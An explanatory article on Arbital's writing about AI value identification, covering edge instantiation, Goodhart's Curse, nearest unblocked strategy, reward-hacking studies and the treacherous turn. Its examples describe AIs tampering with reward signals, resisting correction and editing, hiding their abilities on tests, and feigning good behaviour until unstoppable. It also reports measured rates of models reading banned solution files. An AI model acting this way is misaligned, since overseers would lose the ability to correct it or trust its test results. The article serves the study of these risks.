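# Arbital's pages on the value identification problem

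## Background: how Arbital divided the problem of giving an AI values

The value identification problem is the problem of pinpointing valuable outcomes for a highly capable AI and distinguishing them from other outcomes. The name comes from Arbital, a wiki-like website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and others wrote about AI alignment between 2015 and 2017. AI alignment is the task of building AI systems that produce good outcomes when run. Arbital's writers divided this task into parts, one of which is value identification. It starts from the assumption that people have settled what they value, and it is in principle separate from getting an AI to pursue those things once it can recognise them.

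### The vocabulary of 2014 and 2015

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named a "value loading problem". In *The Value Loading Problem*, a short essay for the website Edge, Yudkowsky (2015) took this to mean the problem of building superintelligences (AIs smarter than any human) that want outcomes good for intelligent life over the long run.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily work out good goals for itself. His argument goes back to David Hume, who noticed in 1739 that writers slide from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be. An agent has beliefs about the world and a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and it tries to get the highest score it can. Its beliefs do not determine the rule. For example, suppose a mind prefers a galactic civilisation of strange and mostly happy beings to a universe of paperclips. Some step in its workings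 ranks the civilisation higher. One can trace that step and describe a slightly different mind, equally well informed, that ranks the paperclips higher.

This is the reasoning behind the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible. It gives engineers a reason to consider an AI's goals, but it does not predict which goals their methods will produce.

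Yudkowsky illustrated why value loading is hard with a hypothetical story in which programmers show a learning AI examples of happy, smiling people, labelled as high in value. At first the AI makes people smile, and the method seems to be passing its tests. When the AI is smart enough, it invents molecular nanotechnology and covers the universe in tiny smiley faces, because the labels fitted smiles as well as they fitted happy people. Yudkowsky called the problem "extremely unsolved". He said the algorithms of 2015 were too weak to exhibit most of the difficulties, so nobody could test a remedy. In this essay, "value loading" covers everything from what the AI learns to what it wants.

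MIRI used other names for the same subject. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), MIRI's research agenda, posed three challenges: build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, specify beneficial goals formally, and make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Its section on goals was headed "The Value Learning Problem". A later version of the report, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), changed the heading to "Value Specification".

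The older heading remained in use as the title of a paper, *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015), which compares specifying values to recognising cats in video. Nobody can write a rule that recognises cats, so engineers train a recogniser on labelled examples. Soares proposed a similarly indirect approach to values, with outcomes in place of images. The paper also distinguishes between understanding what a system's makers intended and being motivated to do it, and Arbital's division depends on this distinction. A system clever enough to work out the intention would not automatically be motivated to follow it, just as people who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction still use contraceptives.

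In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky (2015) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with coining "value alignment problem" for the task of aligning an AI's preferences with human preferences, perhaps in an idealised form. Yudkowsky liked the image of alignment as pointing a rocket in a direction. To him, "control problem" sounded as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way. "AI safety" suggested a speciality separate from building AI, whereas engineers have no theory of bridge safety apart from the theory of building bridges that stay up.

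### The site

Arbital began as a start-up. Yudkowsky pitched it in the summer of 2014 to the programmer Alexei Andreev, who declined but changed his mind in January 2015. Yudkowsky supplied the design and Andreev wrote the code, as Andreev (2018) recalled in *Arbital postmortem*. They wanted a better Wikipedia, with AI safety as its main topic. They opened a private test version to MIRI at the end of 2015, but it took many months for anyone there besides Yudkowsky to start using it. The team turned to explanations of mathematics in 2016, found too few people willing to write them, and then tried to make Arbital a discussion site. The project ended in 2017.

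Yudkowsky was among Arbital's most prolific authors, though Nate Soares and Paul Christiano also wrote for the site. LessWrong, the discussion forum whose team moved the pages to its own site in February 2025, estimates that Yudkowsky wrote about a quarter of a million words. The division of the problem therefore comes largely from his working notes, written when the site had hardly any other users, which may be why its terms are less tidy than they look.

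### The tree of problems

In Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* the problems form a tree, and each has a question attached.

| Problem | Question |
|---|---|
| Value achievement dilemma | How can intelligent life from Earth achieve an acceptable share of its potential value? |
| AI alignment | How can people create AIs such that running them produces outcomes of acceptably high value? |
| Value alignment | How can they create AIs that want to bring about events of high value? |
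| Value identification, or value learning | How can they pinpoint high-value outcomes in the AI's decision-making? |
| Corrigibility | How can they create AIs that do not resist correction after a mistake about value or design? |
| Value selection | What should the word "value" stand for? |

Arbital places value identification under value alignment, and value alignment under AI alignment. Value selection is a separate top-level branch. So is the creation of smarter humans, because the tree allows solutions other than AI if they are easier or safer than alignment and also open a clear path to a good future. An AI in a sealed box that outputs only formal proofs might be safe enough, but it doesn't open such a path, because nobody has a plan for saving the world by learning which theorems have proofs.

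Corrigibility is a safeguard in case value identification fails, and an AI that learns its values is not automatically corrigible. Soares imagined a system that gives very high ratings to lifelike dolls that imitate happiness. The system can predict that further training would lower those ratings and so lead to fewer dolls. If it can remove its own learning mechanism, then by its present ratings, removing it is a good move.

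In these questions, "value" is a placeholder. The Arbital page on the word, now on LessWrong, defines it as whatever the speaker wants, or ought to want, from the final outcome of intelligent life that began on Earth, such as human flourishing or fun. This lets people who disagree about ends work on the same engineering, since most of the candidates raise the same technical problems. Value selection is the problem of choosing what "value" should stand for, and value loading takes that choice as its input.

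Value in this sense is also distinct from the AI's own goal. Suppose engineers build a "Genie", an AI that carries out wishes after checking them with its users. Its internal goal is to follow orders in a certain way. The engineers have succeeded to the extent that running it leads to outcomes people consider highly valuable, which even perfect obedience does not guarantee.

Arbital's tree of problems is useful only to people who reject two views about value. The first is a strong form of moral internalism, which holds that every sufficiently powerful mind comes to pursue the same end, and that this end is the right one. If that were true, nobody would need to align an advanced AI. The second view is that all AIs will have desires of their own, that none will gain enough advantage to wipe out humanity, and that a good future is one in which everybody pursues their own ends and trades.

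A case on the same page gives the clearest test of whether identification and loading differ. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber held that the only proper goal of any agent is to increase the compression of sensory information, which means finding ever shorter descriptions of what it observes. If that were all there was to value, identification would be easy, because the goal has a short definition. Edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring option to be an extreme case that people would not recognise as what they meant, would no longer be a worry. Perhaps someone would still have to define "sensory information" for an agent that rewrites itself. But engineers would still face the loading problem of building an AI that cares about compression rather than paperclips, and that continues to care about it as it modifies itself.

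The test distinguishes the two problems conceptually, but engineers may not be able to solve them separately. In the learning system that Soares sketched, labelled data change the ratings the system uses to pick its actions, so a single mechanism has to both find out what is valuable and make the system act on it.

### Complexity of value

Value identification is a hard problem only if Schmidhuber was wrong and no other simple goal would work either. Complexity of value is the thesis that no short specification captures what people want from the future. According to LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, an AI would need a large amount of data in its preferences to do right without observing humans any further. Complexity here means algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates something. The orthogonality thesis leaves open the possibility that a benevolent AI might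 take hardly more work to build than a paperclip maximiser, but complexity of value rules this out.

The intuitive case starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom and adventure. Reducing the list to one item, such as happiness, could lose other items, even ones that contribute to it. Freedom makes people happier, so an AI that valued only happiness might add some freedom if it had only a little power to change things. A very powerful AI would instead create a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, without freedom.

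Three propositions together imply the thesis. One is that value consists of many independent facts. For example, someone explaining worthwhile happiness to an AI would have to give a series of answers, none of which follows from the earlier ones. The AI first proposes a universe of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. When told that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a relationship good.

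The next proposition is that these facts do not compress into an elegant principle. The argument is that short strings are far scarcer than long ones, so almost no 1,000-byte string has a description even slightly shorter than itself. The page gives the share that can shrink to 990 bytes as less than one in 1,024. This is very cautious, since the saving is 80 bits and the share is therefore at most about one in 2^80, or 10^24. This counting argument is sound for strings picked at random, but evolution and culture produced human values, and a process with a simple rule can produce something intricate. The page includes an extreme example, a small program that finds "value" by re-running evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species. The program would need unrealistic computing power and would be monstrous, so the thesis covers only viable and acceptable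 methods. According to the page, there is also no central demonstration that every simple proposal must fail. The counting argument only puts the burden of proof on whoever offers a simple formula.

The last proposition, fragility, is that an AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. For instance, its definition of a good life might include everything except a conscious being to live it. The example shows that a single omission can eliminate all the value, but not how many omissions would do so.

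The thesis concerns specifications that are complete when the programmers finish, so it does not rule out an AI learning values from people. But it does suggest that this learning will generalise badly. Answering factual questions has a simple core, which is roughly to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. An AI that masters many factual questions is likely to learn this core and do well on new ones. If ethics has no such core, an AI that behaves well on several moral problems may still fail on the next unfamiliar one.

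### The identification page and the pages under it

Yudkowsky last edited the value identification page on 15 December 2015 and left it three sentences long. LessWrong preserves them in *Value identification problem*. One sentence defines the problem, another lists edge instantiation and ontology identification as foreseeable difficulties, and the third lists complexity of value as a central difficulty. The definition refers to an "advanced agent", Arbital's term for an AI capable enough that its goals need deliberate alignment. The page does not contrast value identification with value loading.

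Other pages blur the boundary between value identification and value loading. The stub presents edge instantiation as a difficulty of identification, but the summary in LessWrong's *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* defines it as a problem "for safe value loading". A LessWrong tutorial on ontology identification first defines its subject as "loading a goal into an advanced agent" and soon afterwards treats it as part of value identification. The best hint of a boundary is an aside in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which says that even if an AI has a way to find diamonds in its model of the world, a method of value loading must still turn that into procedures for estimating how much diamond a plan will yield and for finding the best plans. On this reading, identification is one component of loading.

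Arbital's *Value identification problem* is a stub with six pages under it: "Happiness maximizer", "Edge instantiation", "Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data", "Goal-concept identification", "Ontology identification problem" and "Environmental goals". Several of these deal with goals far simpler than human value, such as ones involving diamonds or strawberries, so any difficulty that remains must come from something other than the complexity of human value.

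Ontology identification is the problem of keeping an AI's goal attached to the same things in the world while its representation of the world changes. The standard example is an AI built to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and the AI can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, so that a simple routine can count the diamond in any future it imagines. The AI has unlimited computing power and runs in the real universe, where its experiments eventually reveal nuclear and quantum effects. Because it can consider only atomic universes, its simplest explanation is that it lives in one containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to its webcam. The AI then tries to maximise diamond in that imagined outer universe, and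 what it would do in ours is unclear. A realistic AI would hit the problem much earlier, when it reorganised its internal model for efficiency and the counting routine could no longer find any carbon.

A reader objected in the comments that the difficulty is an artefact of the example, arising because the programmers hard-code a picture of the world and define diamond inside it, which nobody expects to work. The reader argued that an AI that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same mechanism to learn it again under a new physics. A follow-up six months later said that this was still a serious concern and that Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. The objection considerably weakens the diamond example as an argument for difficulty, though, as the commenter granted, there is still some real problem in getting an agent to care about things in the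 world at all.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates that problem with an example. A person wants an AI to put one apricot on a plate, and presses a reward button when they see it there. While the AI has few abilities, it can earn the reward only by fetching an apricot. With more abilities, it could make a cheap fake, take over the button, or tamper with the button's signal. The training targeted a sensory event rather than the state of the world the person wanted. LessWrong's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes the same problem in a case where a teacher shows an AI strawberries through a webcam. The AI receives pixels, but the teacher means the object that caused them.

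Yudkowsky considered two remedies for the apricot case, both untried when he wrote. Engineers could try to point the AI at the hidden cause of its data, or train it not to interfere with its reward as they repeatedly expanded its powers. He thought the training was much closer to being feasible with the software of the day, but he trusted it less. An AI that had only learned not to tamper with the button itself might stop caring about apricots if a stranger began tampering with the button.

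## Why a stated goal fails when it is maximised, and why patches fail

In the apricot example, training taught the AI to pursue a signal, but its users wanted fruit. Even an AI with a goal about fruit could go wrong, because the plan that scores highest may be one that nobody thought of. Arbital's writers made this argument in a very general form, then used two more specific versions to predict what such plans look like and what happens when programmers forbid them.

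### Unforeseen maximum

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* sets out the general mistake. A designer plans to give an AI the utility function U, but judges outcomes by a different criterion, V. Option A has the highest expected U of the options the designer considers. A would also be good by V, so the designer concludes that an AI maximising U will do A, and that building it is a good idea. But the AI searches a larger set of options, which includes both A and an option B that the designer never considered and that has a higher expected U. The AI does B, which is a problem if B achieves much less V than A or does outright harm.

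The standard example is Schmidhuber's compression goal, which he presented in 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. He expected this goal to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied in the question session that it would instead motivate an AI to build devices that generate secret keys at random, use them to encrypt very regular streams of 1s and 0s, and later reveal the keys. An encrypted stream looks like noise, so the AI can't compress it. Once the AI has the key, the whole stream shrinks to a short description. Each revealed key therefore produces an enormous gain in compression, and the AI can repeat this for as long as it can build devices. Building them would satisfy the goal better than doing science and art.

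The inference fails if even one option beats science and art, so it doesn't matter that Yudkowsky did not show that the devices are the best option for such an AI. Arbital's psychological explanation for why designers miss such options is that people look for plans that are good by their own standards, so a strange and worthless plan rarely occurs to them.

### Edge instantiation

Edge instantiation is the claim that an unforeseen maximum, which could in principle be anything, will usually be an extreme case. The main example in Arbital's *Edge instantiation* is the tiny smiley faces from Yudkowsky's Edge essay. The example began as a reply to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested training AIs on pictures of smiling people so that they would aim to make humans smile.

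The faces are tiny because, as Stuart Russell pointed out, maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. To use invented numbers, suppose an AI has 7,000 kilograms of matter and its score is the number of smiles. If every smile belongs to a 70-kilogram person, the score is 100. If the AI makes one-gram smiley faces instead, the score is 7 million. If each face has the mass of a very small virus, about 10^-20 kilograms, the score is 7 × 10^23. The score keeps rising as the faces shrink, and the designer never specified their size, so the maximum is at the smallest object that still counts as a smile.

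This is worse than ambiguity, because an AI that picked at random from everything that counts as a smile might choose an odd example by bad luck, whereas an AI that maximises the number of smiles will choose an extreme one every time. However, maximising only pushes a property to an extreme if it trades off against the goal. The faces become tiny because matter is limited and smaller faces leave more of it for other faces. Their colour doesn't affect the score, so it isn't pushed to an extreme. The worry is about things people value that compete with the goal. For example, an AI that maximised human safety would drive human freedom to zero.

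Arbital uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to test whether a more modest goal would help. Someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, meaning for it to add about four buckets of water and stop. If the AI's score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workplace. The programmers might then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI stays under that limit while building other agents, and they build further agents, which flood the workplace.

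Next, the programmers try an all-or-nothing goal, which gives a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. More water no longer raises the score. But the AI can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by building extra agents that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. This adds 0.0009 to the expected score, and the goal includes no penalty for the resulting flood. A penalty of more than 0.0009 would reverse the choice, but programmers would include one only if they had already thought of the flood.

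A milder design accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the room passes this test, and so does filling the cauldron and shutting down, so something else must determine which one the agent chooses. If the routine that proposes plans favours those that save disk space, the flood might come up first. The agent could also meet its standard by building another agent that does maximise. These examples show only that the milder design permits a flood, not that one is likely.

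Arbital lists three ways out, besides avoiding the whole problem by some other route:

- Full coverage means giving the AI a utility function that includes everything people care about, so that nothing valuable is left for it to push to an extreme. If value is complex, this is a huge task.
- Limited optimisation means building an agent that finds only solutions people would consider normal, with no hard push towards an extreme at any stage of its thinking.
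- Low impact means building an agent that avoids large effects on anything people would regard as important. Nobody knew a formula for this that seemed to have the right meaning, and some strange solutions have little impact anyway.

### Goodhart's Curse

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives a statistical form of the argument, beginning with auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus or minus a random error. The bids are right on average, but the winner probably bid too much, which is called the winner's curse. The optimizer's curse is the same effect in a choice between actions, where the action with the highest estimated value has probably been overestimated.

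The effect is larger when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five actions lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. On average, the highest estimate is about $12 among the good actions and about $96 among the bad ones. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten.

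Yudkowsky combined this with Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, paying programmers for each line of code, as IBM once did, weakens any connection between lines of code and useful work. The resulting claim about AI, Goodhart's Curse, is that if U is an imperfect measure of V, an AI that searches for very high U will tend to find places where U is higher than V. The AI needs no ill will to do this, and a wider search will turn up more errors.

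One remedy is to have the AI treat U as an uncertain estimate of a target, T, and avoid options it is unsure about. But the programmers must define T, and although U gets closer to T as the AI learns more, any gap between T and V remains. Suppose they define T in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats human protests as evidence about T. Later it scans a brain and works out that T ranks feeding people heroin highest. From then on, it learns nothing new about T from people shouting "stop!"

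According to Arbital, nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse occurs, and the page includes a case from the researcher Scott Garrabrant in which maximising still works. Suppose two quantities are positively correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution, but only one of them is visible. Choosing the highest value of the visible quantity is still the best way to get a high value of the hidden one. For instance, let U be V plus an independent error, where V and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Then an option that scores 10 points above average on U will, on average, be only 5 points above average on V, which is still a good result.

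Thomas (2023) found in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that the answer depends heavily on how common extreme errors are. One shouldn't optimise too hard if the error has heavy tails, meaning very large errors are relatively common, but if its tails are light, one "can go full speed ahead". The model assumes the error is independent of V. The smile example breaks that assumption, because the AI makes its tiny faces out of matter that people could have used. So the curse doesn't make every imperfect measure dangerous, but light tails are no protection when the goal competes with what people value.

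A stronger claim is that even a slightly wrong goal would destroy nearly all value. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning for this. Two utility functions may agree closely on familiar options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, where the two no longer agree. The option that the wrong function ranks highest would then be no better, on average, than a random arrangement of matter.

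Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is airtight. It would need a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down. People's values also differ, so if every small difference were fatal, most people would, given enough power, be about as bad for one another as a paperclip maximiser. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than that. This is a good objection to the claim that a goal must be exactly right, but it hardly helps the smile goal, which leaves out almost everything people care about.

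### Nearest unblocked strategy

When programmers notice an AI planning something bad, they can forbid it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what might happen if they kept doing so. In its example, the programmers can see the AI's plans and edit its utility function. The AI's goal is human happiness, and they have already ruled out filling the universe with tiny happy brains. As the AI becomes smarter, it thinks of more options.

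| What the AI plans | What the programmers do |
|---|---|
| Organise files, tell jokes and help landladies take out the rubbish | Add computing power |
| Give people heroin | Subtract 100 points whenever the AI administers heroin to humans |
| Give people cocaine | Add penalties for the other prohibited drugs |
| Develop a new happiness drug that is not on the list | Penalise the AI for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
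| Build a separate system to administer heroin | Extend the penalty to machines in general |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | Penalise anyone's involuntary drugging of people for happiness, while sparing the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| Run advertisements persuading people to take heroin | Penalise AIs for persuading humans to use drugs |
| Help landladies with the rubbish again | Nothing, because all seems well |
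| Alter human brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates | Nothing, because the AI can now prevent them from editing it |

Suppose heroin scores 90 for happiness, cocaine 88 and jokes 10. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin's score to −10, which makes cocaine the best option. The penalty does not change the features that made both drugs score well. In general, X1 is the best available option under the AI's utility function, U1. The programmers add a penalty that covers X1, which produces a new function, U2. When the AI's options next expand, the best option under U2 is often very similar to X1 but just outside what the penalty covers.

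Arbital calls a problem like this patch-resistant, meaning that simple fixes move it elsewhere instead of removing it. Such a problem might still have a solution, such as full coverage, but nobody knows how to build that. With full coverage, the programmers could tell the AI to make people happy without doing anything of low value, and the AI could identify what that ruled out.

The first of the argument's three preconditions is that the AI is searching for options that satisfy some criterion, so that if one option is forbidden, it can find a similar one that also satisfies it. The second is that the domain is too rich for people to list all the similar options. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is strategically almost the same, but nobody can check all the chemicals and tricks that resemble giving people heroin.

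The remaining precondition is that the programmers have not specified exactly what they value in the domain. Chess is too rich for people to identify every good move, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to keep patching how it evaluates positions. A very poor chess program might still show the pattern. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons, banning that move might lead it to move the queen to the left edge for the same reasons.

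People do something similar when a new law bans a profitable practice and they switch to one that barely complies. Arbital therefore recommends limiting AIs to approved strategies instead of letting them do anything programmers haven't forbidden.

### Would anyone build such an AI?

Paul Christiano agreed with most of this in a comment on the Arbital page, but saw it instead as a reason to reject AIs that pursue an explicit, directly defined goal. A design that told an AI to maximise something while avoiding a list of bad solutions looked "totally doomed" to him, and he expected reasonable people to work on other designs. An AI researcher who dismisses the problem might mean that sophisticated AIs won't have goals of that kind.

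Yudkowsky replied that he thought the relevant AIs would maximise something over a rich space of options, and that Christiano might disagree. He expected Christiano to point to approval-directed agents, which choose the actions a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that these would also maximise something once somebody worked out their design in more detail. He promised to edit the page to say that the problem arises when an AI maximises over a rich domain where programmers can't specify values precisely. Christiano's objection therefore limits the argument to AIs that maximise in this way, and the disagreement is about how many designs do.

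In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Stuart Armstrong suggested a way to make patches work better. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its programmers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they need another rule. Armstrong proposed having the robot treat the rules as examples and learn what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases. More ambitiously, an AI might learn from rules such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings" that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether this could work without the AI learning to manipulate people instead.

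One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a long list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simplest one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from the button. Armstrong later wrote in the comments that he no longer really agreed with the post.

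The same discussion includes an early example of patching, from a naval war game. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed a fleet that used warships as fuel tenders (supply ships held back from battle) so that they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole allowed a damaged ship to sink itself so it wouldn't slow down the fleet.

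### Patches and reward hacking

Developers now train language models to earn high scores on tasks, and the models sometimes reward hack, meaning they earn a high score without completing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that modified the tests or the code that scored them. These models fit Christiano's description of an explicit goal only loosely, but their training selects for a high score over a very wide range of possible actions.

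Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested whether instructions prevent a known exploit. They added an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 programming tasks. Software recorded any access to these files. Five models attempted every task under five conditions, ranging from no warning to a ban on reading the admin folder. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model accessed the files.

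| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the "admin" folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

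For four of the five models, specific instructions almost eliminated the exploit. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse under the ban on the folder than under the broader ban on solutions and tests. In one run, GLM-5.2 had already run the files when it reasoned that the ban covered reading their contents but perhaps not running them. This is very close to the pattern in the heroin story, though it is a single run. The low figures are also limited because the software watched only the planted files, so if a model gave up on the folder and cheated another way, the study counted that run as honest.

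Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, came closer to testing repeated patches. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with historical fixes removed. A language model proposed strategies and a second model simulated the results. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a written rule against it, and any later strategy that broke the rule received no reward. They trained the first model on the rewards throughout.

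In the 32 historical cases, the trained model found on average 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real fixes had closed. The same model found 43 per cent when it saw a growing list of patches but received no training. Patching did not reach a stable end, because new rules redirected the search towards subtler loopholes. The scoring encouraged this by giving a strategy extra reward for beating the previous best score. The study is therefore good evidence that a system under pressure to improve its score will move on to other loopholes, but weaker evidence about how often ordinary training creates such pressure.

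Patching can also reach a stopping point. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how a language model's developers used a separate AI agent to look for exploits in their training tasks. The agent found many that their existing precautions had missed. The developers closed these and ran the agent again, and kept doing this until it could find no successful exploit in any of the tasks. But a programming task on a restricted computer is a much smaller domain than the world in which Arbital's AI makes people happy, and the result depends on how well that agent could search.

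## Why good behaviour in testing may not last

The developers who patched their programming tasks stopped when their search agent could find no more exploits. Arbital's *Context disaster* discusses how far a result like this can be trusted once an AI becomes more capable. A context disaster is a change from beneficial to harmful operation when an AI gains intelligence or new options. Suppose an AI behaves well while it is weaker than its programmers and badly once it is stronger. According to Arbital, people who expect alignment to be difficult would say the programmers should be surprised at a level of about 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, because these people can already list several ways for it to happen.

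Arbital compares testing to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from barrel A can support statistical guarantees about later draws from A but not about draws from barrel B, though they may still be informative about B if the barrels are similar. In a sense, every prediction about the future involves a new barrel. Logic can't prove that electrons kept the same mass after 1 January 2017, but it would be unreasonable to doubt it. So the argument that good behaviour in testing may not last depends on specific reasons to think that a weak AI and a strong one differ in a way that matters.

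Testing can also fail for more ordinary reasons. The leading project might be careless, or the AI might get out of its test environment. A strict test might reject every AI that anyone knows how to build, and somebody might then lower the standard. A context disaster can happen even if the programmers avoid all these failures, because the same decision-making system that passed the test can produce a bad result in new circumstances.

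### Three kinds of context disaster

Arbital calls the simplest kind of failure after testing "more options, more problems". While the AI has few options, the one that scores highest on its goal is also good for people. When it has more options, a new one that is worse for people scores higher. A goal learned from data may fit only the options that came up in training. Incomplete patches and Goodhart's Curse can have the same effect.

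In a treacherous turn, a term from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an AI behaves well while it is weak because it expects people to correct it otherwise. Arbital illustrates this with another version of the smile story. The AI gains control of some simple robots and discovers tickling, so the programmers change its goal to rule that out. Later it reads Wikipedia and works out that heroin would produce the most happiness as its goal defines it. But it remembers the tickling incident and predicts that if it gave anyone heroin, the programmers would change its goal again, which would mean much less "happiness" in the long run. It therefore behaves as reassuringly as it can until nobody can stop it.

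Arbital's remaining category, "revving into the red", covers cases where harder thinking makes some part of the AI behave strangely. One example is a decision rule that breaks when the AI considers tiny probabilities of vast effects. The AI assigns lower probabilities to more complicated explanations of the universe. To use invented numbers, an explanation that takes 100 more bits to write down is about 10^30 times less likely, but it might describe a universe with 10^100 times as many lives at stake. If the AI adds up lives without limit, this explanation outweighs the ordinary one by 10^70 to 1, and the AI acts on it. A weaker AI never thinks of such explanations, so it makes sensible decisions and passes its tests. More accurate beliefs would not necessarily help, because the fault is in how the AI weighs outcomes.

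### What the AI and its programmers expect

Arbital also states the first two kinds semi-formally. As before, U is the AI's utility function and V is what people value. V is 0 if the AI is not run at all, so running it is beneficial if V is above 0 and harmful if V is below 0.

A policy is a plan for how to act. At time t, the AI can choose from a narrow set of policies, Π₁. Let π₁ be the policy with the highest expected U among those in Π₁ that the AI has worked out how to carry out. At a later time u, the AI can choose from a wider set, Π₂, and π₂ is its best policy by the same standard. H_t(π) is the V that the human programmers expect at time t from policy π, and A_t(π) is the V that the AI expects from it at that time.

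| Expected V | More options, more problems | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' expectation for the early policy, H_t(π₁) | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| AI's expectation for the early policy, A_t(π₁) | Above 0 | Below 0 |
| AI's expectation for the later policy, A_u(π₂) | Below 0 | Below 0 |

In both cases, at time t the programmers expect a good outcome. By time u the AI expects a bad one and goes ahead anyway, because it chooses its actions by U. When the problem is only that the AI will later have more options, at time t it shares the programmers' expectation, whereas in a treacherous turn it already expects the bad outcome.

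A stricter version of the treacherous turn considers V over different periods. At time t, the AI expects its behaviour to produce positive V up to time u, which is the period of good behaviour, but negative V over the whole future. The programmers expect positive V over the whole future. These conditions don't require an intention to deceive, so they would also fit an AI that knew its programmers were mistaken and didn't correct them. This version also assumes that human values form a consistent utility function and that the AI acts as if it has one, so Christiano's doubts about explicit maximisers apply here too.

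A context disaster is easy to confuse with an unforeseen maximum, and one can cause the other. An unforeseen maximum is a gap between what a designer imagined and what the AI can find, and programmers could see it on the first day of testing. A context disaster is a gap between what people observed and what happens later, so it can happen even to programmers who didn't try to imagine outcomes and relied entirely on tests. It can also happen when nobody wrote the goal down, since the AI may have learned it in training, as in the smile story.

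### Could any test be reassuring?

The legal scholar John Danaher raised a "safety test objection" to predictions of catastrophe. Engineers could keep an AI in a closed environment that simulates real situations, test it rigorously, and release it only after it had repeatedly shown itself harmless. Bostrom answered that behaving well while confined is useful to friendly and unfriendly AIs alike. An unfriendly AI might also fail the harder tests on purpose to hide its abilities. It might even accept being shut down if it expected the engineers to build a successor with a similar goal.

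*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) compared this answer with sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists believe in God and hold that humans can't tell whether apparently pointless suffering serves some greater good. They therefore reject the step from "this evil seems pointless" to "this evil is pointless", much as Bostrom rejects the step from "this AI seems safe" to "this AI is safe". Both appeal to a mind whose plans may be beyond human understanding. If that appeal works, it seems to work against any amount of evidence, so no one could rule out that a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson is already behaving safely only until it has a chance to do otherwise.

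Danaher drew two opposite conclusions and didn't choose between them. The first is that the idea of the treacherous turn should be abandoned or revised because it leads to absurd beliefs. Hume pointed out that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, and people rightly ignore this in daily life. Doubting an AI no matter how good its safety record is looks like the same scepticism. The second is that Bostrom is right and not nearly alarmed enough. If nobody can tell a safe AI from an unsafe one that is waiting for its chance, then nobody can tell whether an AI's short-term benefits are worth having, and people should shut down AI research altogether.

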